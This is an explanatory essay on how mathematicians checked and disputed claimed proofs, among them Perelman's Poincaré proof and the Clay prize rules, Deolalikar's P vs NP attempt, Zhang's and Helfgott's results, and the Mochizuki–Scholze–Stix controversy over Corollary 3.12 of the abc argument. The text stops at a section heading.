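Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a 328-page account of Perelman's proof in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics* in June 2006. The revised version, *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* (Cao and Zhu 2006), describes where they had to add to Perelman's text. One addition concerns the limits he takes near singularities. Hamilton's theorem on such limits applies only to smooth flows, and surgery interrupts the smoothness. Perelman cut the necks where they were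 so thin that, after magnification, the surgery lay far from the region he was studying. Cao and Zhu thought this was not enough, so they also proved that the flow stays smooth for some fixed short time, which allows Hamilton's theorem to be applied.

Another gap affected the geometrization conjecture but not the Poincaré conjecture, since a space that passes Poincaré's test disappears under the flow before its long-term behaviour matters. For spaces that do not disappear, Perelman needed a theorem about regions that collapse over a long time. He announced it in the second preprint and promised a proof, which had not appeared by 2006. Cao and Zhu relied instead on a published theorem of Shioya and Yamaguchi that covers a special case. A European team later found another approach to this step, and Inventiones Mathematicae accepted their paper in October 2009.

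Morgan and Tian wrote out the argument at book length in *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*. They explain that so many earlier claims had been wrong that they felt obliged to give great detail, even if experts found some points laboured. Perelman's third preprint is seven pages long, while their chapter on the same result is about seventy. They still had to correct a formula in that part of the book in 2015, after the mathematician Abbas Bahri pointed out a mistake, but the theorem was unaffected.

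*Science Magazine Has Announced Its Breakthrough of the Year*, a repost of the journal's December 2006 article, dates the consensus on Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture to that year. The International Mathematical Union had awarded him a Fields Medal that August, but he refused it.

Specialists in Ricci flow could check such terse papers because they already knew Hamilton's plan and where it was stuck, so they could read each of Perelman's main steps as an answer to a question they had been asking. The first ten sections of the first preprint hold for spaces of any dimension and do not depend on the rest of the programme, so experts could check and use them without deciding whether he had proved the Poincaré conjecture. Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi had also published their own proof of the final step, that the flow ends in a finite time.

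### The dispute over credit

Cao and Zhu first called their article a complete proof of the two conjectures. Their mentor, Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist at Harvard, promoted it in lectures. According to an article reprinted in Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde (2007), he told an audience that Cao and Zhu had completed the proof a few weeks earlier and that Hamilton deserved most of the credit. In the written text, *Structures of Three-Manifolds*, he called their account the first complete and detailed one and described Kleiner and Lott's new notes as sketchy at several important points.

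In July 2006 Kleiner and Lott complained that Cao and Zhu had used their notes without attribution. Cao and Zhu apologised, wrote an erratum and changed the article's title. In the revised version they say that full credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture belongs to Hamilton and Perelman. The dispute never cast doubt on the proof's correctness, but it shows that credit is hard to assign when a paper only sketches a proof, because whoever fills in the details can claim to have finished the work.

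### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

The Poincaré conjecture was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems, so the institute had to decide whether a proof that no journal had refereed could win. Its present rules, the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, date from 26 September 2018, eight years after the institute made the award, and replace all earlier versions.

| Subject | What the rules provide |
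|---|---|
| Solution | It must be complete and must answer the official description of the problem. For P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes problem, a solution in either direction counts. For the others, the institute may award the prize for a counterexample that settles the problem, or a small separate prize for one that merely forces a rewording. |
| Qualifying Outlet | The solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The outlet needs a named editorial board, an editor able to choose a suitable referee, a published refereeing process that ensures verification by experts, and a place on the list kept by MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. |
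| Power to relax | The institute may relax or drop any of these conditions on the outlet if experts whom it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. |
| Two years' wait | At least two years must pass after the qualifying publication, and the solution must survive at least two years of rigorous examination by mathematicians. |
| General acceptance | The institute decides whether the solution has this. It may consider independent articles and books, conferences, awards and any other sign of consensus. |
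| Examination | If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. |
| Credit | The institute may give the prize to one person, divide it or withhold it. It pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may name the author of that work in the citation or include them in the award. |

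According to the web page that introduces its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts no direct submissions for the prizes and will give no further guidance. The institute has sole authority to interpret the rules, keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years unless its boards agree otherwise, and does not have to explain its decisions.

A proof posted only on arXiv has not appeared in a Qualifying Outlet, because arXiv does not referee papers. The rules allow two ways around this. The institute could waive the refereeing condition if its own experts advise that the proof is probably right. It could also accept a refereed account by other people as the publication, because the rules require the solution to be published in a suitable place but do not say that the prize-winner must have written the published version.

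The second reading fits Perelman's case, although the institute's older rules, which applied then, also allowed other forms of publication. In its 2010 announcement, the institute cited the detailed accounts by other teams and several years of scrutiny by mathematicians as the verification that the proof needed. It did not identify which publication started the two-year period. The American Mathematical Society published Morgan and Tian's book in August 2007, and the institute made the award on 18 March 2010, two years and seven months later. Before the award, according to the EMS Newsletter (2010), the institute's advisory board had asked Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Andrew Wiles to consider whether the proof was correct and who deserved credit for it.

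The two-year wait is short, since the errors in Kempe's and Voevodsky's work took longer to surface. It gives specialists time to read a proof but cannot guarantee that they read all of it, so much depends on the committee and on whether independent authors have written out the argument in full, as they had for Perelman.

Perelman turned down the million dollars (*Mathematician turns down $1 million prize for proving the Poincare conjecture*, Physics Today, July 2010). He told the Russian news agency Interfax that he considered Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own. The institute's current clause on earlier insights would allow it to divide a prize in such a case.

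### Deolalikar's paper on P and NP, 2010

Specialists can reject a preprint much faster than they can accept one. On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, e-mailed experts a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not to find. Stephen Cook, who formulated the question in 1971, told colleagues that the claim looked relatively serious. Within two days the manuscript had spread widely online, and complexity theorists, logicians and physicists were examining it on the blog of the computer scientist Richard Lipton.

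Deolalikar worked with k-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving k of the variables. When the conditions are random and there are enough of them, the solutions split into a vast number of separate clusters, which physicists had studied for years. Deolalikar argued that if a fast algorithm for k-SAT existed, the whole set of solutions could be described with relatively few parameters, and that the clusters make such a description impossible.

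Critics quickly tested the argument on k-XORSAT, a problem they already knew to be easy, in which each condition requires either an odd or an even number of the chosen variables to be true. Random instances of k-XORSAT produce the same kind of clusters, but computers solve them quickly by the ordinary elimination method for linear equations. An argument that infers difficulty from clustering would therefore wrongly conclude that k-XORSAT is hard. Critics could see from this that something was wrong with the plan before they found the faulty line.

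The logician Neil Immerman then pointed out that Deolalikar's logical framework covered only a restricted class of fast algorithms. Tao noticed that the manuscript used "few parameters" in two senses. A fast algorithm gives a simple description of the solutions together with its intermediate steps, but the description of the solutions alone may not be simple. Deolalikar had argued that k-SAT has no simple description of the solutions alone, which does not rule out a fast algorithm.

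Within about a week the experts agreed that Deolalikar's proof had failed. He posted revised drafts, but none of them answered these objections. Blum's 2017 claim was rejected in much the same way. Complexity theorists are unusually well equipped for such cases because they can test any new argument against easy problems and known obstacles. These tests cannot show that a proof is right, so someone still has to read an argument that passes them.

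### Zhang's theorem on prime gaps, 2013

Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He submitted his paper to the Annals of Mathematics on 17 April 2013 and spoke about it at Harvard on 13 May. The next day The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, relayed the news that the journal's referees had already reviewed the paper. The referees called the result "a landmark theorem in the distribution of prime numbers" and recommended acceptance. The journal formally accepted the paper on 21 May, less than five weeks after receiving it.

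The referees could move quickly because everyone in the field knew what was missing. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown, in the corrected version of their work, that bounded gaps would follow if the primes were spread evenly enough among the possible remainders on division by a number q, leaving aside remainders that share a factor with q. A theorem from the 1960s guarantees this even spread, on average, for q up to roughly the square root of the size of the primes. The method of Goldston and his colleagues needed it for slightly larger q, and experts had failed for years to get past the square root.

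Zhang got past it by raising the exponent from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/584, though only for those q that have no large prime factors, and he showed that this was enough. He built on estimates that John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had developed in the 1980s, and the Annals chose them as referees. They had to check a new combination of tools they knew better than almost anyone, in a single part of a plan they already trusted.

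Other mathematicians then tested the theorem by using it. Tao organised an open online collaboration, Polymath8, whose members worked through the proof, simplified it and cut the bound from 70 million to 4,680 within a few months. In November 2013 James Maynard reached 600 by a simpler method that does not need Zhang's new estimate, so mathematicians no longer had to rely on Zhang's paper or its referees to accept bounded gaps.

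### Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, 2013 to 2026

On Monday 13 May 2013, the day of Zhang's Harvard talk, Harald Helfgott posted a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Scientific American's *Goldbach Variations* gives the example 91 = 7 + 41 + 43. Helfgott's survey *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2014) dates the first complete version of the proof to that day.

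Helfgott's claimed proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture relied on known methods even more than Zhang's did. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov had proved the conjecture for all odd numbers above some constant C. Helfgott (2013), in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true*, notes that the best value of C by 2002 was still about 10¹³⁴⁶, far too large for any computer to check all the smaller cases. He lowered it to 10²⁷.

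Vinogradov's approach, the circle method, expresses the number of ways to write n as a sum of three primes as an integral around a circle. Near fractions with small denominators, in regions called the major arcs, the integral can be estimated accurately and gives a main term. On the rest of the circle, the minor arcs, the method gives only an upper limit on the integral's size. If the main term exceeds all the possible errors combined, n can be written as a sum of three primes. Helfgott's work consisted largely of making every error estimate explicit and small enough for this argument to work from 10²⁷ onwards. *Proof of the weak Goldbach conjecture* reposts a comment in which Tao likewise said that the challenge lay in making all the estimates effective and choosing the parameters well.

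A computer check covered the smaller numbers. Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, built a ladder of primes in which neighbouring primes are never more than about 4 × 10¹⁸ apart. Given an odd number n, one picks a prime p from the ladder just below it, so that n − p is an even number of at most 4 × 10¹⁸. Other researchers had already confirmed that every even number greater than 2 up to that limit is the sum of two primes, so n is the sum of three. Helfgott estimates that a single processor core can build the ladder up to 10²⁷ in about 25 hours, so anyone can repeat this part.

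The computer check reaches almost 9,000 times further than the main argument needs, so the theorem would survive a small error in one of Helfgott's constants. It might not survive a large error in the bounds for the minor arcs, and to rule one out somebody had to verify several hundred pages of inequalities. The plan of the proof was never in doubt, but it gives a reader no quick way to tell whether a particular constant is right.

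The process took so long partly because Helfgott was a careful author. The first version had some problems, which he believed he had fixed. In 2015 Annals of Mathematics Studies, a book series, accepted his manuscript and left it to him whether to make major revisions. He chose to do the serious rewrite that one referee had recommended, and asked for at least one more round of refereeing. By December 2019 he had released only the parts he considered essentially ready, and in July 2024 he wrote that he was still not ready to share newer versions. In his list of publications, Helfgott gives the book's length as 561 pages and says that it will replace the preprints. Meanwhile, many number theorists treated the conjecture as proved on the basis of his drafts.

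Perelman's readers wrote out his proof in several versions within four years. Helfgott did most of that work himself, and his readers had less to gain from joining in, since the proof refined an old method and, in Tao's opinion, would probably not lead to the stronger conjecture about sums of two primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 11 November 2026 that a computer had finally checked the whole proof, which had passed formal verification by the day before. By then, AI systems could translate long proofs into code that software can check.

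## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, 2012 to 2018

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture rests on a theory that he developed largely alone. Helfgott's proof was long but used a method that number theorists knew, whereas Mochizuki's readers had to learn his theory before they could check the proof. Several got stuck at the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent five days in Kyoto discussing it with him, and the two sides reached opposite conclusions about whether it was valid.

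### The conjecture

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c that have no prime factor in common. The radical of such a triple, written rad(abc), is the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime counted once. The conjecture is that, for every positive number ε, only finitely many triples satisfy

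c > rad(abc)^(1 + ε)

In most triples the radical is much larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210. According to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), only seven of the 3,044 triples in which a and b lie between 1 and 100 have a radical smaller than c. One of the seven is 1 + 8 = 9, where 8 is 2³ and 9 is 3², so the radical is 2 × 3 = 6. Mathematicians rate such triples by their quality, which is the power to which one must raise the radical to get c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23.

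A far more extreme triple is 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵. Here c is 6,436,343 and the radical is 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042, which gives a quality of about 1.63. Both triples satisfy the inequality when ε is 0.2, but only the second does when ε is 0.5. If the conjecture is true, only finitely many triples satisfy the inequality for each positive ε, however small. No computer search can prove this, because a search can check only finitely many triples.

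The exponent must be greater than 1, because infinitely many triples have c larger than the radical. For example, 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ gives such a triple for every positive integer n. The middle number is a multiple of 8, so its radical is at most a quarter of its size. The only other prime dividing any of the three numbers is 3, so the radical of the triple is less than three quarters of c.

Many other results would follow from the conjecture. One explicit version, in which c is always less than the square of the radical, would give a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and the three numbers have no common factor, the radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Then zⁿ would be less than z⁶, so n would be at most 5, and mathematicians had proved the theorem for n = 3, 4 and 5 long before Wiles.

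Like Wiles, Mochizuki starts by turning the equation, here a + b = c, into an elliptic curve. Fesenko's *The effective abc inequality and how it was applied* gives the curve as y² = x(x + a)(x − b). Its discriminant is (abc)², apart from powers of 2, and its conductor is essentially rad(abc). In a closely related conjecture, Lucien Szpiro proposed that the discriminant is at most a constant times the conductor raised to the power 6 + ε. When a, b and c are all of similar size, (abc)² is roughly c⁶, so Szpiro's inequality limits c to roughly the radical. Mochizuki had shown in an earlier paper that the full abc conjecture follows from an inequality of this kind for a suitable family of curves, and the new theory was meant to prove that inequality.

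### Four papers that few people could read

Mochizuki works at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto and was already well known for his results in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a curve can be recovered from its fundamental group. This group records the symmetries of the curve's coverings. He had proved that certain curves can be recovered completely. In the abstract of an October 2010 talk, *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, he described a theory he had been developing for the previous decade. In August 2012 he put four papers on his website and submitted them to a journal. Together they came to more than 500 pages and relied on about 500 pages of his earlier work.

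The abc conjecture relates addition (a + b = c) to multiplication (the prime factors of a, b and c). Inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, aims to separate the two operations and measure how far apart they can be moved. Mochizuki builds several copies of the arithmetic surrounding one elliptic curve and calls each copy a Hodge theater. Mochizuki (2012), in *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III*, describes them as "miniature models of conventional scheme theory", which is the standard language of modern algebraic geometry. He joins the copies by links that respect multiplication but not addition, then uses anabelian geometry to work out what can still be determined about one copy from inside another. He argues that the remaining uncertainty is small enough to give the inequality needed for the conjecture.

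Readers found the papers extremely hard. Some definitions ran for pages and led to theorems almost as long, with proofs that amounted to the statement that the result followed immediately from the definitions. In an essay for Inference, an online review of science, the mathematician David Roberts noted that Mochizuki often replaces standard terms with invented ones and explains them through metaphors, such as "mutually alien" copies, that even mathematicians find unhelpful. Mochizuki devoted two long preparatory papers to one of the new notions, the Frobenioid, and later told readers that they could ignore three sections of the first.

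The theory also had no easier cases for specialists to start with. Wiles's method gave striking results even for restricted classes of elliptic curves, so specialists could test it piece by piece. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, recalled that Mochizuki described his own approach as "all or nothing" and knew of no weaker version that would still give an interesting inequality. Other researchers had little reason to learn the tools for their own purposes. Roberts searched a database of mathematical papers and found three that mentioned Frobenioids, all by Mochizuki, compared with 47 that mentioned Scholze's perfectoid spaces, which are about as recent.

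Mochizuki was reluctant to leave Kyoto, so mathematicians elsewhere could not question him face to face in their own departments, as they had questioned Perelman. His supporters put more of the blame on the readers. In *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, Fesenko estimates that 90 per cent of the world's experts in anabelian geometry are in Japan. He says that a professional number theorist would need two or three years of study to master IUT, though some doctoral students have done so with almost no background in the field. The shortage of experts and the time needed explain why so few people could judge the papers, but the objection that emerged between 2012 and 2018 concerned one short passage and came partly from an expert in Mochizuki's own field.

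### The workshops and the passage where readers stopped

Scholze, then 24 and already known for absorbing new mathematics quickly, was one of the first readers. He thought most of the long theorems in the two middle papers were valid but insubstantial. Corollary 3.12 in the third paper is the only result in those two papers whose proof is longer than a few lines, and partway through the nine-page proof he could no longer follow the logic. He believed the proof was flawed but mostly kept his opinion to himself, expecting others to resolve the matter. In May 2015 he e-mailed Mochizuki a question about another part of the theory, and the answers did not satisfy him.

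Ivan Fesenko, Minhyong Kim and Kobi Kremnitzer organised a workshop in Oxford on 7–11 December 2015, with funding from the Clay Mathematics Institute (*Oxford Workshop on IUT Theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* (2021)). Mochizuki took questions by Skype. Several of his associates tried to explain the main ideas, but Conrad, who attended, wrote that a "cloud of fog" seemed to descend over the listeners. Within days of posting this account, Conrad received unsolicited e-mails from three mathematicians, including Scholze. All three had worked through the papers alone and understood them up to the proof of Corollary 3.12.

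The three readers had apparently got stuck independently, so their agreement is better evidence of a problem than any one person's confusion, though it did not prove that the step was wrong. Mochizuki knew that readers had trouble with this passage. According to his list of changes to the third paper, *Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory III* (2014), in March 2014 he added a figure and two further explanatory remarks and referred to them at the start of Step (xi), where the proof reaches its conclusion.

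A second workshop took place at RIMS on 18–27 July 2016. RIMS's *Brief report on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016* records 56 registrations and 15 people who had also attended the Oxford workshop. The comments the organisers published afterwards in RIMS's *Feedback on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016* are warm. One participant, Jamshid Derakshan, called the proof deep and beautiful. But in late 2017 the number theorist Matthew Emerton was still complaining that no expert who claimed to understand the argument had managed to explain it to those who did not.

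Emerton was responding to a December 2017 rumour that a journal whose editor-in-chief was Mochizuki had accepted the papers, which the journal denied. In a blog post, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that "ABC is a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else". Scholze decided that the discussion had become too sociological, since people kept saying the papers did not feel like a proof without saying where they failed. In a comment below Calegari's post, he wrote that he could not follow the logic after Figure 3.8 in the proof of Corollary 3.12. Shigefumi Mori, a Fields medallist at Kyoto, then offered to arrange a meeting with Mochizuki, and Scholze asked Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry at Frankfurt, to come with him.

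### What Corollary 3.12 compares

Mochizuki needs to prove Szpiro's inequality for elliptic curves, which in logarithmic form is that a quantity D is at most about 6d. At each prime where an elliptic curve has bad reduction, it has a number called its Tate parameter. The more times the prime divides the curve's discriminant, the more times it divides the parameter. D is the total size of these parameters on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly the logarithm of the discriminant. The quantity d depends on which primes are involved and on the number system that contains the curve's coefficients, but not on how many times any prime is repeated.

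Mochizuki works with a root r of the Tate parameter, and the total size of r is D/2ℓ. A classical function called a theta function takes values at certain points of the curve that are essentially r, r⁴, r⁹ and so on, where the exponents are the squares j² for j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2. He calls r the q-pilot and the list of powers the theta-pilot. The size of r to the power j² is j² times the size of r, and these squares make the inequality useful.

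The theta-link joins two Hodge theaters. It matches the theta-pilot in the first with the q-pilot in the second, so that r, r⁴, r⁹ and so on together correspond to r alone. This is possible because the link preserves only part of the arithmetic. As a rough analogy, suppose each power of 16 is matched with the same power of 2, so that 16 goes with 2 and 256 goes with 4. This matching preserves multiplication, since 16 × 16 = 256 and 2 × 2 = 4, but not addition, since 2 + 2 = 4 while 16 + 16 is 32, not 256.

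Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes the theta-pilot in terms that make sense on both sides of the link. The description leaves some choices open, which Mochizuki calls indeterminacies. The result is a region that covers all the possible positions of the theta-pilot. Corollary 3.12 then asserts that this region, measured from the second theater, is at least as large as the q-pilot there:

−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|

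The left side is the logarithmic volume of the q-pilot, and the right side is the logarithmic volume of the region. Mochizuki argues that, because of the theta-link, calculating the region's volume is a second way of calculating the q-pilot's volume, with some blurring that can only make the answer bigger.

Scholze and Stix (2018), in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, estimate both sides of the inequality. For ℓ = 5 the theta-pilot consists of r and r⁴. Leaving out the error terms, their estimate of Mochizuki's version becomes

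−D/10 ≤ 1.5d − D/4

The term D/4 is the average of D/10 and 4D/10, the sizes of r and r⁴. Rearranging gives D ≤ 10d, a real limit on the discriminant. Larger values of ℓ lower the factor of 10, to about 7.6 for ℓ = 7 and about 6.01 for ℓ = 101, very close to the 6 that Szpiro's conjecture requires. The actual argument uses large values of ℓ that grow with the size of the curve's discriminant.

Now suppose that the squares drop out, so that both values in the theta-pilot count as having size D/10. The inequality becomes

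−D/10 ≤ 1.5d − D/10

and D cancels. All that remains is that d is not negative, which everybody knew already. So the claimed proof of the abc conjecture depends on whether the squares are still there when Mochizuki compares the two sides.

### The objection of Scholze and Stix

Mochizuki met Scholze and Stix in a seminar room in Kyoto between 15 and 20 March 2018, with one day off. *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15–20, 2018* (Mochizuki, 2019) records that his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi was the only other participant. The four kept the talks secret until the last session had ended. Mochizuki mostly explained at the whiteboard, and the visitors challenged him.

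Scholze and Stix's objection is about how to measure sizes on the two sides of the theta-link. Each pilot has its own copy of the real numbers, and each theater has another copy for its ordinary sizes. Comparing sizes from different copies requires deciding how the copies correspond. Stix compared this to using measuring sticks, and told Quanta Magazine that if a stick shrinks by a factor that nobody controls, "you lose control over what the inequality actually means".

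Scholze and Stix object that Mochizuki's paper uses the word "pilot" in two senses. They call a pilot abstract when it is just the generator of a simple multiplicative system, with no record of which number it came from, and concrete when it is an actual number, such as r⁴, with an actual size. The theta-link matches two abstract pilots, which have the same size, D/2ℓ, on the natural scale. To make the abstract theta-pilot represent the real sizes of r, r⁴, r⁹ and so on, one has to stretch the scale on the theta side by j².

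Scholze and Stix drew the copies of the real numbers as a loop, with arrows for the maps from one copy to the next. If every arrow is the natural map, the loop is consistent, but the factors j² disappear and the inequality becomes empty. If one arrow includes j², the factors survive, but the loop is no longer consistent, because carrying a size all the way around it multiplies that size by j². Stix told Quanta Magazine that this was like M. C. Escher's staircase, which keeps climbing but ends up lower than it began.

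Scholze and Stix put this objection to Mochizuki at the end of the fourth day. On the last day he answered that the loop is consistent once one takes the indeterminacies into account. They replied that, as far as they could see, the indeterminacies would then have to blur sizes by a factor of at least the order of ℓ². That would also wipe out the squares, since the largest of them is of the same order. They concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy.

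To make this argument, Scholze and Stix simplified the theory drastically. They treated each Hodge theater as little more than a copy of the original curve, and identical copies as the same object. They argued that this was harmless, partly because by Mochizuki's own theorem the fundamental groups in the papers contain the same information as the curves. They could not find any place where the proof needed to work with the groups instead. This was surprising, because the theory was supposed to depend on anabelian geometry, and it suggests that either the extra machinery does nothing or Scholze and Stix missed what it does.

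### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki accepts part of the criticism. In his report on the talks, he writes that nobody disputes that the theta-link leads to contradictory sizes if one works inside a single theater, and that this was the starting point of IUT. But he denies that his proof works inside a single theater. In his view, Scholze and Stix created the contradiction by removing the labels that keep the two theaters apart.

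He illustrates this with two positive numbers, A and B, defined so that −2B = −A, which plays the role of the theta-link. A theorem that −2B ≤ −2A + 1 plays the role of Theorem 3.11. Together they give −A ≤ −2A + 1, so A is at most 1, a bound like the one in Corollary 3.12. If someone also assumes that A = B, the definition makes both numbers zero, which contradicts the assumption that they are positive. That contradiction comes from the added assumption, not from the theorem.

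The example is logically sound, but it does not answer the objection. A and B are ordinary numbers on one line, so the example assumes that sizes from the two theaters can be compared with the factor of 2 intact. Scholze and Stix argue that a consistent comparison yields, in these terms, only −2B ≤ −A + 1. With the definition, this reduces to 0 ≤ 1, which is as trivial as their version of Corollary 3.12. The disagreement is over which theorem Mochizuki has proved, and the example assumes the stronger one.

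His general point that mathematicians sometimes have to keep matching objects apart has better support. Project LANA (2026), a group trying to check IUT with the proof software Lean, gives an example using the integers and the polynomials with coefficients modulo 3. In both systems, every nonzero element is a product of primes in only one way, apart from signs. Both also have infinitely many primes, so pairing off the primes gives a perfect match for multiplication. The match fails for addition, because 1 + 1 is the prime 2 in the integers but −1 in the polynomials. Treating the two systems as one would therefore lead to the false conclusion that 2 equals −1.

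The match preserves the greatest common divisor, which can be described through multiplication alone, but not size, because the prime 2 can be paired with a prime polynomial of any degree. Comparing sizes across such a link therefore requires a further argument, and Mochizuki relies on Theorem 3.11 for it. Project LANA warns that its example leaves out too much of IUT to explain the actual proof.

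In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, a point-by-point reply, Mochizuki (2018) insists that the loop "never occurs" in the proof of Corollary 3.12. He says that Theorem 3.11 places the objects from both sides of the theta-link in one common container, though this introduces the indeterminacies. He says the container has a single way of measuring volume, so there are no separate scales to reconcile. He also rejects the charge that he confuses abstract and concrete pilots, and calls the distinction one of the most central aspects of the theory.

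Mochizuki complained that the first version of Scholze and Stix's report, from May 2018, never mentioned the method of Theorem 3.11, the indeterminacies or several other key notions. Their revised version mentions them and adds that under their simplifications Theorem 3.11 becomes trivial, though not false. If that is right, the theorem cannot supply the extra information that the corollary needs. Mochizuki replies that the simplified theorem is no longer his, because his method cannot be applied once the copies have been merged.

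The two accounts also differ on why the talks ended without agreement. Scholze and Stix write that Mochizuki could not convince them during the week that their simplifications were not allowed. Mochizuki writes that when he tried to explain this on the last afternoon, they stubbornly refused to let him use separate labels for the two sides. He thinks progress in understanding IUT takes months of discussion and a week is never enough. He also reports that colleagues who heard about Scholze and Stix's objection were astonished and sometimes burst out laughing.

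Fesenko says that the report attacks its own oversimplified version of IUT, and that this version does lead to a contradiction but has nothing to do with the original. He objects that the report uses phrases such as "it seems to us" where it should give proofs. To support the original papers, he cites referees who worked for eight years, about 20 mathematicians who sent Mochizuki more than a thousand questions and remarks, and a series of workshops and seminars. This shows that people worked hard on the papers, but it cannot settle whether a particular step is right. Several seminars also studied Voevodsky's paper on motivic cohomology for years before he found the false lemma in it.

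### How other mathematicians read the exchange

Both sets of documents became public in September 2018. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had studied the papers in depth, told Quanta Magazine that Scholze and Stix had found a way the argument could not possibly work, and that if the proof was correct, it had to work in a much subtler way. Kim thought sceptics might consider the matter closed, but he wanted to check further before deciding.

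In a blog post, *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, the mathematical physicist Woit (2018) judged that Mochizuki had not effectively answered the objection. Woit, who did not claim to be an expert, compared the exchange to a referee's report and an author's response, made public for unusual reasons. In a comment below the post, a number theorist who had spent about six hours on the documents complained that Mochizuki's long report never discussed the distinction between abstract and concrete pilots. That is a fair criticism of the long report, but the point-by-point reply does address the distinction.

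Some objections to IUT are weaker than Scholze and Stix's. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by someone who visited Mochizuki several times and eventually came to agree with the two critics. It compares Mochizuki's labels to a command that stops software from evaluating an expression, so that a user can write "2 + 2 = 5" without it being rejected. But the theta-link matches parts of two structures, much as one can match whole numbers with polynomials, and such a match does not have to be a false equation. An error arises only if someone uses the match to carry over something it does not preserve.

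Roberts is a category theorist, and category theorists routinely treat two objects as the same if there is a suitable match between them. He compared Mochizuki's ban on this to forbidding a boxer to use his fists. However, two objects can match when some of their structure is ignored but differ when it is included, and what carries over from one to the other can depend on which match is chosen. Scholze and Stix might therefore have treated two objects as the same at the wrong stage. Roberts pointed out that even if they had, Mochizuki's papers could still contain a gap in Theorem 3.11 or Corollary 3.12.

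### What each side would have to show

Mochizuki would have to write out the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 so that a number theorist outside his circle could follow it. Above all, he would have to show that the region and the q-pilot are measured on one scale, and that the squares are still present when they are. Proving that his critics used a different theory is not enough. In January 2019 he rewrote Step (xi) as eight smaller steps over three and a half pages. By July 2026, Project LANA, which includes both Kedlaya and Hoshi, had still not reconstructed a proof of the required compatibility.

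Scholze and Stix claimed that Mochizuki's papers do not contain a proof and that no small modification would rescue the strategy. For the first claim, they only had to show that a necessary step does not follow as written, and it helps their case that other readers had stopped at the same step. The second claim needs more support because it covers every slightly modified version of the argument. They supported it mainly with a simplified model and their certainty that restoring the details it left out would not help.

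Mochizuki asked Scholze and Stix for specific proofs that would close this gap. One concerned the log-link, another link in the theory, which uses logarithms to mix addition and multiplication. Scholze and Stix treat its two ends as the same object. Mochizuki asked them to prove that this leaves the definition of the theta-link unchanged, though he said the idea seemed absurd to him. Such a proof would justify one of their main simplifications. Showing that the definition does change would invalidate the simplification, but would not by itself prove Corollary 3.12.

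The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on Mochizuki. Even if Scholze and Stix's model misrepresents IUT, the inequality still needs a derivation that other people can check. Kirti Joshi, who has developed his own version of the theory, takes roughly this position. His *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that Scholze and Stix are wrong and that Mochizuki's proof is also incomplete.

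Roberts warns the sceptics that a proof that is hard to read may still turn out to be right, and gives the example of Kurt Heegner. In 1952 Heegner, a private scholar in Germany, published a solution to the class number problem, a famous question in number theory. Experts thought it had a fatal flaw, partly because it was so hard to follow, but it was essentially correct.

The dispute is harder to settle than the one over Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, to which Simpson had a counterexample, although he could not say which step of the proof was wrong. Scholze and Stix objected to a specific step in Mochizuki's proof but had no counterexample to the abc conjecture. Number theorists did not expect one, because most of them thought the conjecture was true. The journal accepted Mochizuki's papers in 2020, although the disagreement over Corollary 3.12 continued.

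## Journal publication and the abc dispute since 2020

On 5 February 2020, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS) accepted Mochizuki's papers, seven and a half years after he submitted them. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, and his own institute in Kyoto edits it. Nearly two years before the acceptance, Scholze and Stix had told him that they saw no proof of Corollary 3.12, the inequality on which the abc argument depends.

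### How the journal handled the papers

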